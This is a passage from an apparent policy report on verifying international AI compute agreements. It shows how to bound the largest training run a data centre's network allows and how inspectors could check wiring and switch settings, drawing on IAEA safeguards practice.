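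With optical switches, an operator could show an inspector a site divided into isolated groups of 64 chips, then rejoin the groups moments after the inspector left. But the fixed cabling sets some limits. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* notes that the wiring inside a cube cannot change, and that an optical switch can only connect fibres plugged into it. An inspector who knew where every fibre ended could work out all the topologies the operator could create, however the mirrors were set during the visit.

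### How large the networks are in late 2026

Google's largest scale-up networks are more than a hundred times the size of Nvidia's current ones. Nvidia's standard unit, the NVL72, joins 72 accelerators. A unit doesn't always fill a single rack. Lee and colleagues explain that Meta spreads each unit of its GB200 version over two racks of 36. The next version Meta expects, based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, also has 72 accelerators. Nvidia had planned a larger rack, but problems with a circuit board have delayed it, according to a report from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis relayed in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026).

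Google now makes one TPU designed mainly for training, the TPU 8t, and another designed mainly for running models, the TPU 8i. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the size of a pod as 9,600 chips for the TPU 8t and up to 1,152 for the TPU 8i. If an operator partitioned a site by removing its whole scale-out network, a site with Nvidia racks would be left with groups of 72 accelerators, but a site with TPU 8t pods would still have groups of 9,600.

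For scale-out networks, operators publish a mixture of design limits and actual installations:

- **Google:** Siman-Tov and Singh write that the company's new Virgo network can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips in a two-layer, non-blocking, multiplane design. Its bisection bandwidth is up to 47 petabits per second. That is about 700 Gbit/s for each chip in one half of the network, or 350 if Google's total counts both directions.
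- **Oracle:** Oracle advertises multiplane clusters that can grow to 131,072 accelerators "and beyond". The number is exactly what two layers of 512-port switches allow.
- **OpenAI:** Araujo and colleagues describe training runs on about 50,000 and 75,000 accelerators. OpenAI has installed the same technology at its site in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.
- **Meta:** The Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, already has hundreds of thousands of accelerators in several connected buildings, according to Lee and colleagues. Meta plans to expand it to about a million.

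The figures for Google and Oracle are the maximums their designs allow, and neither company has necessarily filled such a network. Prometheus is the largest installation of the four, but its buildings share oversubscribed links, so it is not comparable to a single non-blocking network of the same size. Google also states that its software can train across more than a million TPUs in multiple clusters.

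The boundaries of a site are not obvious either. Prometheus occupies traditional data centre buildings, newer ones designed for AI, and temporary structures that Meta can put up quickly, all connected by miles of fibre. Lee and colleagues describe the whole as "functioning as a single machine", so an inspection of one building would cover only a fraction of it.

### Would a site built only for inference look different?

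A site that only served users could connect the chips running each copy of the model through a scale-up network and leave out most of the other networking. Its servers might have no network cards for scale-out traffic, or only a few slow ones. Its leaf switches might have hardly any links to a spine, and there might be no high-capacity layer between buildings. It would still need a front-end network to receive users' requests and load new models.

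In practice, large operators have reasons to build the fast network anyway, because low delay between chips is as much a feature of modern inference as of training. Mixture-of-experts models need all-to-all exchanges in inference too, while users wait for the answer. Google designed the TPU 8i's network for this pattern. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that in a pod of 1,024 chips, data makes at most seven hops between chips, compared with 16 in a torus of the same size.

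The same equipment can also be used for both training and serving. Gupta and Mugazambi present the TPU 8t and 8i as specialised products, but write that both "support the full AI lifecycle" and that Google optimised the 8i partly for post-training, the training that follows a model's first long run. Siman-Tov and Singh describe the Virgo network as suitable for both training and serving, and StorageReview, a trade publication, reports that it connects the two kinds of chip in a single network. A shared network lets an operator switch chips between the two tasks as demand changes.

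A fast scale-out network is thus poor evidence that a site is for training, but the lack of one is better evidence that the site cannot currently do large-scale training, provided that the scale-up pods are small and the front-end network is slow. Even then, an operator can rebuild the site. Two years before Lee and colleagues described Prometheus, the New Albany site was a conventional data centre that handled web traffic.

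## How is the largest possible training run calculated from a network?

A capacity bound is the amount of arithmetic that a group of accelerators could do in a stated time, minus what the group would lose by waiting for data. Published sources contain the parts of this calculation, but none shows the full calculation for an inspector who has to start from a site's wiring. This report combines those parts into the procedure below and calculates its own figures for an invented example site.

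### From a wiring diagram to a number of FLOP

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw the network as a graph. The points are accelerators, network cards and switches, and the lines between them are links, each marked with its speed.
2. Choose a data rate, and find the groups of accelerators that can exchange data at that rate or faster.
3. For the largest group, multiply the number of accelerators by their peak FLOP/s, their utilisation and the length of the run.
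4. Work out how much the group's links would slow down each training step, and reduce the result accordingly.
5. Repeat with lower data rates, which merge the groups into larger ones. The highest result is the capacity bound.

The graph has to include the network cards, where the planes of a multiplane network meet, and the front-end network.

The second step is more accurate when it uses the total speed of all the links leaving a group, divided by the number of accelerators in it, rather than the speed of a single cable. A single cable's speed overstates the bandwidth each accelerator gets in an oversubscribed network and understates it in a multiplane one. In a fat tree, an inspector can calculate this layer by layer. In a less regular network, the bottleneck is harder to find because it may not fall at the boundaries between racks or buildings.

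In their model of large training runs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a network by the speed and latency of each of its levels and mostly ignore its topology. In one example, servers hold eight GPUs each, with 600 GB/s per GPU inside a server and 50 GB/s between servers, counting both directions. An inspector could describe most fat trees in the same way, adding a level wherever the network is oversubscribed.

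The multiplication in the third step is standard. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain to developers how the EU's AI Act applies to them, including its thresholds for training compute. One of the two methods that the European Commission describes for estimating a model's training compute is:

C = N × L × H × U

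Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. They can reach that accuracy because they know how long their run lasted and can measure utilisation, whereas an inspector calculating a capacity bound has to assume values for both.

The fourth step compares two times:

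computation time = FLOP per step / (accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

communication time = data to send per step / link speed

If the accelerators can send data while they calculate, the step lasts as long as the larger of the two times. If they have to stop calculating in order to communicate, it lasts as long as the sum. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats these as the lower and upper limits on the real time. The upper limit is never more than twice the lower one. The reduced result is then:

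capacity = N × L × H × U × (computation time / step time)

For an upper bound on capacity, it is safer to assume that computation and communication overlap, because this gives the higher figure. Adding their times also counts some delay twice if the utilisation figure comes from a real training run, because that figure already reflects time the accelerators spent waiting for the network.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model can carry out the fourth step more thoroughly. It searches the possible combinations of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for the one that takes the least time on a given network. Their main calculation starts from the size of a training run and a deadline and looks for the smallest cluster that could meet it, which is the reverse of an inspector's calculation. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) presents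 a public tool based on the same model. The tool assumes ideal conditions, and the underlying model leaves out equipment failures. Its results are therefore too high for planning a real run, but an inspector who wants an upper limit would prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

### One site, joined and divided

Suppose that a site has 16,384 H100-equivalents in 128 pods of 128. Each accelerator has a 400 Gbit/s port for traffic to other pods, and utilisation is 40%, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B on the same number of H100s. If a fast network joins all the pods, then in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) the site can perform:

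16,384 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the network is good, this figure doesn't need to be reduced further, because the run is far smaller than the ones where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect data movement to become a problem.

If no links connect the pods, the largest group is a single pod:

128 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Cutting the links lowers the capacity bound for a 100-day run by a factor of 128, but the same isolated pod could perform 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it ran for two years.

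How long a run should an inspector allow for? A developer gains nothing by continuing a run for so long that a competitor could start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, turns this into a time limit, using a formula from earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues:

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

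Each rate in the formula is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. The computing speed that a dollar buys currently grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods threefold, and spending on frontier training runs 3.5-fold, so the formula gives about 4.5 months. Under a strict agreement that slowed yearly growth to 6%, 50% and 3% respectively, it gives about 24 months (740 days).

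| Length of run | All 128 pods joined | One isolated pod |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 4.5 months | 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 years | 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

An agreement that slowed AI progress would therefore also require its inspectors to consider longer runs. Rahman discusses a proposed treaty that would ban initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A 100-day run on the isolated pod stays below that limit, but a run longer than about 228 days exceeds it. A partition that looks adequate for a shorter run can therefore be inadequate for a longer one. Rahman points out that a longer run also gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to discover it, but that safeguard is separate from the wiring.

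### How slow do the links have to be?

Most real networks are somewhere between fully joined and fully divided. Suppose the links between the pods are oversubscribed 7:1, as in the top layer of Meta's Llama 3 cluster. Each accelerator then has about 57 Gbit/s of bandwidth between pods.

To test whether this restricts training, suppose the operator trains a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with a complete copy in each pod and the same batch of 16.8 million tokens. At 40% utilisation, the computation for each step takes 6.3 seconds. Each pod has to send and receive about 810 GB of gradients per step. Scher and Thiergart used the same volume, with a slightly shorter step, to calculate their figure of 131 GB/s. Divided among 128 accelerators, the 810 GB comes to 6.3 GB each, or 51 Gbit.

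At 57 Gbit/s, the exchange takes 0.9 seconds. If it overlaps with computation, the step still lasts 6.3 seconds, and the capacity bound stays at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it doesn't overlap at all, the step lasts 7.2 seconds and the bound falls by 12%, to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Less favourable assumptions make little difference to the conclusion. Sending the gradients at 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the traffic, and a standard all-reduce roughly doubles it again. The exchange then takes 3.5 seconds, well within the time for computation. Even if the exchange and computation did not overlap at all, the site could perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, still more than 80 times the capacity of an isolated pod.

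The table shows what happens as the links get slower, using the original assumptions.

| Rate per accelerator between pods | Oversubscription | Time for one exchange | Capacity in 100 days, with overlap | Capacity in 100 days, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | None | 0.13 seconds | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 57 Gbit/s | 7:1 | 0.9 seconds | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
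| 8 Gbit/s | 50:1 | 6.3 seconds | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 Gbit/s | 400:1 | 51 seconds | 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 0.1 Gbit/s | 4,000:1 | 8.4 minutes | 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

With full overlap, the network could be oversubscribed up to 50:1 without reducing the capacity bound. Reducing the bound tenfold would take a ratio of about 500:1. A hundredfold slowdown, which Scher and Thiergart suggest as a target for limits on training, would take about 5,000:1. Ratios like Meta's, at most 7:1, therefore hardly restrict training.

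Slowing the links at first reduces training only slightly, because communication takes up so little of an ordinary training step. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart point out, eliminating communication that takes a tenth of the time would save only a tenth. Further cuts in link speed reduce training proportionally only once the links are so slow that communication dominates the step.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures that fit this pattern for a much smaller model, with 5 billion weights. When each step involved one second of computation, ordinary data parallelism between data centres needed 85 Gbit/s to keep the accelerators busy half the time, and 183 Gbit/s to keep them busy 90% of the time. With five seconds of computation per step, it needed 17 and 37 Gbit/s.

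Below a certain speed, slowing the links further no longer lowers the capacity bound. At about 63 Mbit/s per accelerator, or 8 Gbit/s for a whole pod, the 128 pods together train no faster than one pod alone. With slower links than this, an operator would do better to train in a single pod, so the bound stays at 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An agreement would have to require smaller pods to lower it further.

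### How the assumptions change the answer

**Utilisation.** Capacity is proportional to utilisation as long as the network isn't the bottleneck. At 30%, the joined site could perform 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and at 50% it could perform 7.0 × 10²⁵. Even an unusually skilled operator probably couldn't exceed 85%, because H100s can usually achieve only 80–85% of their claimed peak speed, according to How To Scale Your Model. At 85%, the site would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twice the original estimate.

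**Number precision.** An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the operator could train at 8 bits with the same utilisation, the joined site's capacity would double to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission counts operations the same way at any precision, so under its rules this would be a larger training run. An inspector who counts H100-equivalents by their 16-bit speed could therefore underestimate a site's capacity by half. The error could be larger or smaller with other chips, because the ratio between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds varies.

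Higher precision or utilisation matters much less when the links are slow. If communication takes longer than computation, and the two overlap, then for a dense model the capacity is:

capacity = 6 × tokens per step × link speed of one pod × length of run / bytes per gradient number

This formula does not include the speed or number of accelerators. At 1 Gbit/s per accelerator, or 16 GB/s per pod, the result is 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and faster accelerators would not change it.

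**Link speed.** The data rate that an inspector chooses in the second step can affect the result more than utilisation and precision combined. At the site with 7:1 oversubscription, an inspector who groups only accelerators that can exchange data at 100 Gbit/s or more finds 128 separate pods, and might report a capacity of 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. With a threshold of 50 Gbit/s, the same network forms a single group with a capacity of 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating the calculation at lower rates avoids this problem, because it tests whether the slower links are still fast enough to be useful.

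**Training method.** The formula for slow links includes the number of tokens per step, which the operator can change without altering the network. Arcee AI's Trinity Large used batches of up to 134 million tokens, eight times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. With batches of that size and links of 1 Gbit/s per accelerator, each step of the example run would involve 50 seconds of computation and 51 seconds of communication. Capacity would rise about eightfold, from 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to almost the full 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although some of that computation might be wasted on an oversized batch.

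The formula also assumes that pods use only data parallelism between them. Combining it with other methods can reduce traffic and makes it easier to use more accelerators. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when link speed is the bottleneck and the developer combines three or four methods, utilisation falls only with the cube root or fourth root of the number of accelerators. Eight times as many accelerators would then complete four to five times as much training, whereas the formula predicts no gain.

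Low-communication training changes the calculation much more. In the same 5-billion-weight example with one-second steps, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* puts the link speed needed for 90% utilisation at 3 Gbit/s instead of 183 Gbit/s. However, such methods get less out of each operation as the number of separate groups grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* reports that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation, and extrapolates to a sixfold loss with 10,000 groups. By the same extrapolation, 128 pods would lose a factor of about 2.6, so the 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP they could perform in 100 days would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A capacity bound should therefore state which training methods it assumes.

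### Computation that needs no fast network

All of these estimates treat training as one long series of steps in which a model learns from existing text. Developers increasingly also use models to produce training material. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points to synthetic data and to training methods such as self-play that rely heavily on inference-style computation. The accelerators that generate this material can work in isolated pods because they only need to send finished text.

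Whether such work counts towards the size of a training run depends on the rule. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible towards the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the most capable models, even when the developer discards most of the results. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and the computation for all 100 counts.

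Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes 6. If the operator generates ten tokens for every one it keeps, using a model of the same size, each token kept takes 20 FLOP per weight to generate and 6 to train on. Counting generation, an isolated pod's training run would then total about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than 4.4 × 10²³. The other pods could easily do the generating, since together they have 127 times as many accelerators. A very slow link could carry the text, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 H100s needs only about 45 KB of it per second during training.

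Counted this way, the run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, although the largest connected group can perform less than half of that. A bound calculated from the wiring applies only to the part of a training run that updates the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that interconnect limits might do little to slow training if most of its compute went to generating high-quality data.

### Present wiring and possible wiring

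An inspector can calculate one capacity bound for the site as it is wired today, and another for the site as it could be wired with equipment already there, such as spare switch ports, unused fibres and network cards without cables. The graph for the second bound should also include the links that the operator could add with this equipment.

The difference between the two results depends on how long the changes would take. The European Commission's guidance offers a simple way to handle this. When the number of chips changes during a run, developers apply the formula to each period separately and add up the results. For a site that starts out divided, the main contribution comes from the days that remain after the operator has joined the pods:

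capacity after rewiring ≈ daily capacity of the joined site × (length of run − days needed for rewiring)

With its pods joined, the example site can perform about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP per day, more than an isolated pod can perform in 100 days. If joining the pods takes 30 days, the site could perform 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by day 100. If it takes 120 days, the largest possible run by day 100 is still the isolated pod's 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But over two years, even the 120-day rewiring would leave 610 days for training, enough for a run of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times what the original wiring would permit.

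xAI's Colossus cluster provides some evidence of how quickly an operator can wire a large site. Khashab and colleagues report that it reached full capacity in four months, whereas conventional large data centres grow to capacity over one or two years. They consider the network perhaps the hardest part to get working quickly. It can involve hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, some of which don't work at first, for instance because dust from the construction site has got into the connectors. Four months is therefore a useful reference point for building a large network from scratch, but some changes could be faster. An operator that already has the switches in place might only need to plug in cables between them.

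If only the settings of ordinary or optical switches separate the pods, reconnecting them takes almost no time, so the present settings don't lower the capacity bound, even for a 100-day run. The bound for an isolated pod would then hold only if there were some way to keep the settings unchanged.

Scher and Thiergart see the ease of changing a network as both an advantage and a weakness. If large training runs later became safe, an agreement could allow them again without anyone having to replace chips. But a government that left the agreement could restore the fast connections just as easily.

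## How would inspectors check the wiring and switch settings?

A capacity bound is only as reliable as the wiring diagram it is based on, which normally comes from the operator. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and five would restrict the data rate or delay between chips, which someone would have to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use today, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

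A network inspection could follow the same order as inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has long experience of checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors would start with the operator's plan, then count the equipment, read the switches' records, trace cables, and try to send data across any boundary the operator claims exists. Seals and cameras would cover the time between visits.

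### The plan and the equipment

At a nuclear plant, the state first describes the plant's design in a questionnaire, and inspectors then visit to verify that the description is correct and complete (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). They check again periodically until the plant is decommissioned. The IAEA also lists the plant's essential equipment, including anything that affects what the plant can do.

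For a data centre, the description would list every switch, network card and patch panel, and the port at each end of every cable. It would have to include the front-end network, spare equipment and fibres leaving the site, because training traffic could use any of them. Operators should already have much of this in digital form. In Nokia's *AI Cluster with Backend, Frontend, and Storage Networks* (2025), a tested reference design, the operator registers each switch and link in the management software.

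The plan commits the operator to claims that inspectors can check, such as that a particular port is empty, but it doesn't prove that those claims are true. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, propose a way to strengthen such commitments at uranium enrichment plants. The operator records the plant's status every day in a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox". Inspectors arrive on random days and compare the latest entry with what they find. Under such a system, a data centre operator who rewired the site would have to declare the change or risk being caught with a false entry.

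Inspectors can count switches and ports without using the operator's software. The example site has 16,384 accelerators in 128 isolated pods. With 64-port switches, a non-blocking network for one pod needs four leaf switches and two spine switches, and uses every port. The whole site therefore needs 768 switches. If inspectors find exactly 768, with a declared cable in every port, nobody can link two pods through these switches without unplugging a declared cable. If they find 800, the operator has to account for 2,048 extra ports.

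The count gives the maximum number of links the equipment can support, but it doesn't show where the cables go. It is also reliable only if the equipment matches its label. Baker and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved, namely how to check that a chip's scanned layout matches its documented design.

### Records from the switches

An inspector can map all the active links from records the network already keeps, and can also collect the settings that determine which devices may communicate. On Ethernet networks, many devices use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), in which each device regularly sends its name and port number down every cable and stores what it receives from the other end. On InfiniBand networks, a program called the subnet manager finds the devices and links, then assigns addresses and routes.

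Reading the switches' own records is the fastest way to cover a whole site, but it depends most on the operator's software. An operator who can change the software on a switch can also change what it reports. Even unaltered records leave out cables whose ports are turned off.

The records are still useful because they have to agree with other evidence. Each link should appear in the records of the devices at both ends, in the declared plan, and as a physical cable in the data centre. An operator who falsified one record would have to falsify the others to match, and could not know in advance which cables the inspectors would trace by hand.

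### Tracing a sample of cables

Inspectors can trace a cable from one port to another through any patch panels and trunks, sometimes by shining a light into one end of the fibre. This shows that the two ports are connected that day, without relying on the operator's software. But a site may have millions of links, so inspectors would have to trace a random sample.

The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

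n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the total number of items, D is the number of false ones, and β is the acceptable probability of missing every false one. The table shows the formula applied to 10,000 links.

| Undeclared links among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 296 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,589 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

A sample of 300 would therefore probably expose a hidden network of 100 links, but would almost certainly miss a single hidden link. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an undeclared link when they check it. The IAEA treats the chance of recognising one as a separate probability, which lowers the overall chance of detection. Its standard detection probabilities for sampling are 20%, 50% and 90%, so 95% is a demanding target.

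To work out how many undeclared links an operator would need, inspectors would start from the smallest training run that the agreement prohibits. The IAEA does the equivalent for nuclear material. It starts from the amount that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and works out the smallest number of containers that someone would have to falsify to obtain it.

At the example site, an isolated pod can perform 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. The operator could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time by joining just three pods with two 400 Gbit/s cables. If the three pods shared a batch of the size used for Llama 3.1 405B, each training step would take about four and a half minutes, and exchanging the gradients over those cables would take less than a minute. Inspectors would have to trace about 25,000 of the roughly 33,000 links in the site's scale-out network to have a 95%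 chance of finding at least one of the two cables.

To use the whole site for a run of 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator would need at least 127 cables to join the 128 pods. It would need about 400 to keep the accelerators busy at Llama's batch size, because each pod would need three cables to carry its 131 GB/s of gradients. Inspectors could find at least one of 127 cables with 95% probability by checking about 760 links, or at least one of 400 by checking about 250. They can therefore use sampling to check compliance with a high limit on training at a site of this kind, but not a low one.

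A single cable is most dangerous when it connects large groups of accelerators. If the operator divided the site into two halves of 8,192 accelerators each, one 400 Gbit/s cable between them could carry the gradients of a Llama-sized model in about 16 seconds. With batches as large as Arcee AI used for Trinity Large, the computation for each step would take about 50 seconds, so the single cable could restore the site's full capacity.

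Inspectors also have to draw their sample from the physical ports, including those the operator declares empty, rather than from the operator's list of links. If they checked 300 entries on the list and found them all accurate, they still wouldn't know whether any links were missing from it. Sampling ports still misses links between pieces of equipment that inspectors don't know exist.

An agreement could reduce the need for sampling by requiring the operator to put each group of accelerators in a separate room or locked cage. Inspectors could then check every cable that passes through the walls, since there should be far fewer of these than cables inside. This would help most when the accelerators are in a few large groups, because that is when one missed cable matters most.

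### Sending data across a boundary

Inspectors can also ask for a transfer between two accelerators that the operator says are in separate groups. Engineers already have the tools for this. Nokia tests its design by measuring data rates between network cards and by running all-reduces and other exchanges used in training.

If the data arrives, the test proves that a path exists and can carry at least the measured rate. This is strong evidence that a site could train a large model. For example, an all-reduce across all 16,384 accelerators would show directly that they can work together at a given speed.

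If nothing arrives, inspectors learn much less, because no number of failed transfers can prove that there is no path. There may be no cable, or the operator may have blocked the transfer in a switch, turned off a port, or directed the test to the wrong network. Inspectors could bring their own test devices to avoid relying on the operator's servers, but the operator's switches would still control where the data goes. The test is still worth doing because it may reveal a route that nobody thought to declare, for example through the front-end or storage network.

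### Seals and cameras

These checks describe the site on one day. To detect later changes, the IAEA relies on seals and surveillance. A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or container, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Some IAEA seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs every opening. Inspectors have to examine the seal, the way it is attached and the container itself, because someone could get in through the back of a cabinet without touching the seal on the front.

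Inspectors could seal cabinets that contain patch panels and fit sealed covers over empty ports. If the inspectors supply the seals and cameras, this evidence doesn't depend on the operator's network software. Scher and Thiergart propose combining cameras with regular random inspections, and monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can substitute a fast cable for an approved slow one. They consider these checks straightforward, but expect it to be harder to rule out secret communication devices. A wireless link of 500 Mbit/s, similar to the speed of a 5G phone, might be enough for a pod to take part in training designed for slow connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

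Routine repairs would be a burden because technicians would keep having to open sealed cabinets. Some states let plant operators attach the IAEA's electronic seals to items they are shipping, which is a possible precedent. A technician might similarly replace a faulty cable and reseal the cabinet under a camera, leaving a log for inspectors to compare with the repair record.

Someone also has to review the recordings. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports that the IAEA's cameras in parts of enrichment plants are nearly always triggered by motion, which generates thousands of files a month. Cameras in a busy data hall would probably record more. Neither cameras nor cabinet seals can detect a change in a switch's settings.

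### Settings, mirrors and missing cables

An operator can divide a site's network by changing settings, moving the mirrors in optical switches, or leaving out cables. All three methods could give the same result in a transfer test, but some are much easier to undo than others.

| How the operator separates the groups | How the operator can rejoin them | Time needed | What inspectors can see on site |
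|---|---|---|---|
| Settings in switches and network cards | Change the settings remotely | Probably minutes | Nothing |
| Optical switches | Move the mirrors by software | Milliseconds for the mirrors, longer to restart the work | Where the fibres end |
| Missing cables | Install cables, and switches if there are no free ports | Probably hours to days with spare ports; months for a new network | Cables, switches and empty ports |

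Cloud companies use network settings to keep customers' traffic separate. A virtual network attaches a label to each customer's traffic, and the switches deliver it only to ports with the same label. Nokia's design gives each customer a separate routing table, called a VRF, so the switches have no route from one customer's servers to another's. InfiniBand uses partition keys, which are 16-bit numbers that the subnet manager assigns to ports. Two ports can exchange data only if they have a matching key and at least one of them is a full member of that partition.

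These methods work well when the operator wants to keep customers apart. Under an AI agreement, inspectors may not trust the operator, which controls the software that assigns the labels and keys. Because the cables between the groups are still in place, the operator could use that software to reconnect them.

The mirrors in Google's TPU pods move within milliseconds, so inspectors would gain little by recording mirror positions during a visit. They could instead ask the operator to remove the fibres that would join the groups, so that the partition depends on missing fibres rather than mirror positions.

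Of the three kinds of partition, only missing cables leave something that seals and cameras can protect. An operator with free ports and a few hundred spare cables could still reverse this kind of partition in far less than the four months xAI needed to build all of Colossus, so the equipment count has to include spares.

If an agreement relies on settings, inspectors would need to be present or monitor the site continuously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification of how declared sites use their chips, and would allow limits on bandwidth and latency between chips. It notes that American slaughterhouses are already forbidden to operate without government inspectors on site.

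### The comparison with centrifuge plants

Inspectors face a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants, where pipes connect centrifuges into groups called cascades. If an operator feeds the output of one cascade into another, the same machines can enrich uranium further. As with accelerators, whether the equipment can do forbidden work depends partly on how the operator connects it.

The main centrifuge-owning countries, the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a method of inspection in 1983, after more than two years of negotiations called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. According to Boyer and colleagues, operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request. For plants up to a certain size, the negotiators expected 4 to 12 visits a year. The IAEA's glossary lists visual observation, radiation measurements, sampling and seals among the activities inside the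 halls. By comparing what they see with the verified design, inspectors can notice pipework that should not be there.

Random visits are effective against violations that last a long time. Boyer and colleagues calculate the probability of detection as:

1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r

T is the number of days on which the violation is visible, T₀ is the number of days on which it could take place, and r is the number of visits. If an operator joined isolated pods for a 100-day training run during a year, inspectors would have a 72% chance of finding the connection with four random visits that year, and a 98% chance with 12.

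The calculation assumes the connection is still there when the inspectors reach it. An operator who had joined the pods through settings or mirrors could separate them again well within two hours. A crew might also be able to unplug a few hundred cables in that time, but cameras could record them doing it. Boyer and colleagues suggest using cameras in a similar way at enrichment plants, where inspectors would turn them on when they announced a visit.

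A case from Iran shows that unannounced visits can reveal a changed connection, though sometimes only days later. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), inspectors made an unannounced visit to the Fordow plant on 16 January 2023. Iran was operating two connected cascades of 166 centrifuges each, one of which had modified pipes that made it easier to reconfigure. Later that day, Iran changed the connection between the cascades. Inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, five days later. The IAEA told Iran that it should have declared the change in advance, and Iran supplied an updated design questionnaire on 25 January.

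A five-day delay could be too long for a data centre. If the operator of the example site joined all its pods, the site could perform 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and would pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. The delay would matter much less for a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the site would take about three months to reach.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Fordow's two cascades had 332 centrifuges in total, while a large AI site may have millions of links. Enriching uranium also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples from surfaces, so they may detect forbidden work even after the operator has restored the pipes. A cable leaves no such trace of the data it carried, and the operator can copy a finished model and remove it from the site.

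Even with these advantages, the nuclear system had a serious gap. The 1983 agreement did not address undeclared feed, uranium that an operator puts into the cascades without reporting it. Boyer and colleagues write that the IAEA did not deal with the problem in earnest until 2005. Inspectors were visiting enrichment plants as many as 21 times a year without any specific way to detect low-enriched uranium made from undeclared feed. Network inspectors who check only declared switches and cables could likewise miss equipment that the operator had not declared.

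Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined verification in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with on-site inspections as a backup, and warn that inspection rules would need constant revision as AI changes. The monitoring they propose would draw on data such as electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. This data might reveal an undeclared data centre, but it would probably not show that someone had joined two pods inside a declared one.

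### What a network plan reveals

Developers may fear that inspectors will learn their trade secrets. A network plan contains no model weights, training data or code, but it shows how many accelerators a company has and how large a group it expects to use for one model. It may also give clues about how the company divides its models. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, for example, the reduced bandwidth between pods of 3,072 accelerators would have suggested that Meta meant to keep the heaviest traffic within each pod.

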